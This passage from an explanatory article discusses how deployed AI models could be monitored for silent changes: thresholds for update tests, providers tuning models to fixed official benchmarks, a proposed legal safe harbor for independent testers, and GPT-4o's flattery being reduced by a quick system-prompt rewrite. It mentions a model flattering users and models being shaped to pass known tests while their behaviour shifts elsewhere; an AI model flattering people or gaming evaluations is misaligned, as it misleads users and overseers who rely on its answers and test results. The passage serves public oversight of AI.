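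Thresholds are also hard to set. Abraham and Bucknall call theirs illustrative and leave the numbers to regulators. Chishti and colleagues want companies that build on these models to test updates before adopting them. As an example, they suggest that a coding assistant should pass more than 95 percent of its database tests. In a run of 100 tests, an unchanged model that passes 96 percent in the long run would miss that threshold by chance 37 percent of the time. A lower threshold would cause fewer false alarms but let more real declines through. Chishti and colleagues concede that they chose their thresholds by intuition. Their method also assumes that the customer can refuse the update, which is impossible when the provider changes the model without asking.

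Companies have an incentive to prepare for fixed tests. Abraham and Bucknall expect some providers to do well on the official questions while their models change in other ways. They suggest rotating the questions or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they don't think this would solve the problem. The choice of measure matters as much as the questions. Facchini's tests of DeepSeek showed that a bias can move from the size of investments to the choice of whom to fund, which a rule measuring only amounts would miss.

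Outsiders can look for such gaps only if they are allowed to test the models, and some companies' terms discourage this. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbor for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight, and compare it with existing protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing. Testers would have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The timing of the notice would matter, because a provider that knew about a test in advance could give the tester's account special treatment.

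Providers would also lose some freedom to change a model quickly, and Abraham and Bucknall expect them to resist that loss. Users sometimes benefit from that freedom, as when OpenAI quickly rewrote GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce its flattery. A duty to log the new prompt within a week would not have delayed that fix, but a duty to finish a full re-evaluation first could have left the flattering version in place for longer.
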